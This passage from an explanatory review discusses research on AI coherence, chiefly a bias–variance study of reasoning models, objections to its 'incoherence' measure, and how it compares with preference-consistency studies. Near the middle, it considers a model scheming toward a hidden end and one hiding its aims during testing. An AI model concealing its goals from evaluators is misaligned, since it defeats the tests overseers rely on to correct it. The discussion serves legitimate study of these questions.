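One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, variance also made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

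The results for size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The team also trained small models to copy, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, they improved faster at heading for the right point than at being consistent, so variance made up more of their remaining error. In the paper's survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

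Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If Agent 3 calculated four payments and sent their average, its variance would fall from 100 to 25 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent can't average its attempts this way when each one has lasting effects.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They add that a badly chosen training objective would still be dangerous, because a model could pursue it consistently.

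### Objections to the bias–variance study

Online critics of the paper objected most strongly to the word "incoherence". Agent 4 gets the highest possible incoherence score even though it is never more than $1 off, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question gets the lowest. A good poker player, who bluffs unpredictably, would also look incoherent on this measure despite having a clear goal. One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

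Bias does not show that a model has a goal, because a heuristic such as "always pick the first option" also produces the same error every time. High variance does not rule out a goal either, because a model that picks one of several rankings at random in each conversation will have high variance even if it pursues that ranking competently until the conversation ends.

Another objection is that answers may scatter because the questions are difficult, not because the reasoning is long, since models both reason for longer and make more mistakes on harder questions. Comparing attempts at the same question was meant to control for difficulty. But one critic argued that a long chain of plausible reasoning can reach more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. If so, the result would reflect the questions rather than the model.

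When the models in the paper were allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning by itself therefore doesn't seem to make the answers less consistent. An unusually long attempt may simply be long because the model had difficulty and tried several approaches.

Critics also thought the paper overstated its findings on size, since in most comparisons error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, it fell on four of five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, replied that two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the copied search program, showed a clear rise, and that only the language models gave mixed results. The survey and the search experiment are the weaker evidence, however. The survey records opinions, and the small models in the search experiment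 missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming at something else.

Sohl-Dickstein also defended the measure's relevance, arguing that a model scheming towards a hidden end would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. If capable models have little bias, a wrong goal that appears in one attempt is unlikely to persist in the next. This argument is reasonable for behaviour that researchers can measure, but a critic pointed out that a model that hid its aims during testing would show little bias in the tests. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of Hägele and colleagues' accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the revised version describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

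### Why studies disagree about scale

Mazeika and colleagues report that coherence rises with capability, while Hägele and colleagues find that it sometimes falls. Both findings can be true of the same models. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, and a larger one has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 16. The larger model's answers vary far less, so it should produce fewer cycles and fit a ranking better. But variance makes up 80 per cent of its error, compared with 50 per cent for the small model, so its error-incoherence is higher.

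The studies also ask different things of a model:

| Study | What counts as coherent | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | One ranking predicts choices between outcomes | Better fit |
| Wang and colleagues | Few cycles among tasks that the model then carries out | Fewer cycles, though less clearly for work tasks |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A better outcome never does worse against a fixed alternative | No simple trend: Ministral 3B beat GPT-5.4 without reasoning |
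| Hägele and colleagues | Errors are the same each time | More coherent on easy questions, not on the hardest |

Of these measures, only the last, from Hägele and colleagues, needs a right answer. It can detect a model that consistently prefers the wrong thing, but only where researchers have already decided what the model should do. A preference study can't detect this because a choice between, say, a clinic and a library has no correct answer from which to measure bias.

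The length of the task also matters. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared single decisions with sequences of decisions. In the single decisions, a model divided money between itself and someone else. Most models split it about evenly, and their choices fitted a standard formula in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In the sequences, the model was looking for work and accepted or refused each job offer. Patient searchers hold out for better wages, so the team could estimate each model's patience from the offers it refused. The job-search choices were harder to reconcile with any consistent preferences.

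Even in single decisions, the models kept more money for themselves when the team described the division as a currency exchange. Most of the models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more consistent. Still, the result suggests that a ranking that fits a questionnaire well may fit poorly over a long task, and Mazeika and colleagues' trend comes mostly from short answers.

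Reasoning also has mixed effects. Unusually long attempts have more scattered errors, yet reasoning before an answer reduced several of the inconsistencies described earlier, moving the exchange rates between lives closer to 1 and making preference reversals between gambles less common. Reasoning might make a model more consistent by letting it apply values that its quick answers express badly, or the model might be working out what a textbook would recommend. In the first case, the reasoned answers should agree with most of the model's other choices, as Grace expects of an agent that corrects itself. In the second, they should follow the textbook even where the model's other choices consistently depart from it.

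Comparing a small model with a large one is most useful when researchers separate random inconsistencies from systematic ones. If greater capability only removes noise, most of the preference cycles that disappear should involve options of nearly equal value. The inconsistencies that remain should keep their direction, as GPT-5.6 Luna's bias towards endorsing proposals did when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with other symbols. Less noise would make such a bias easier to see, but removing the bias would take training aimed at its cause.
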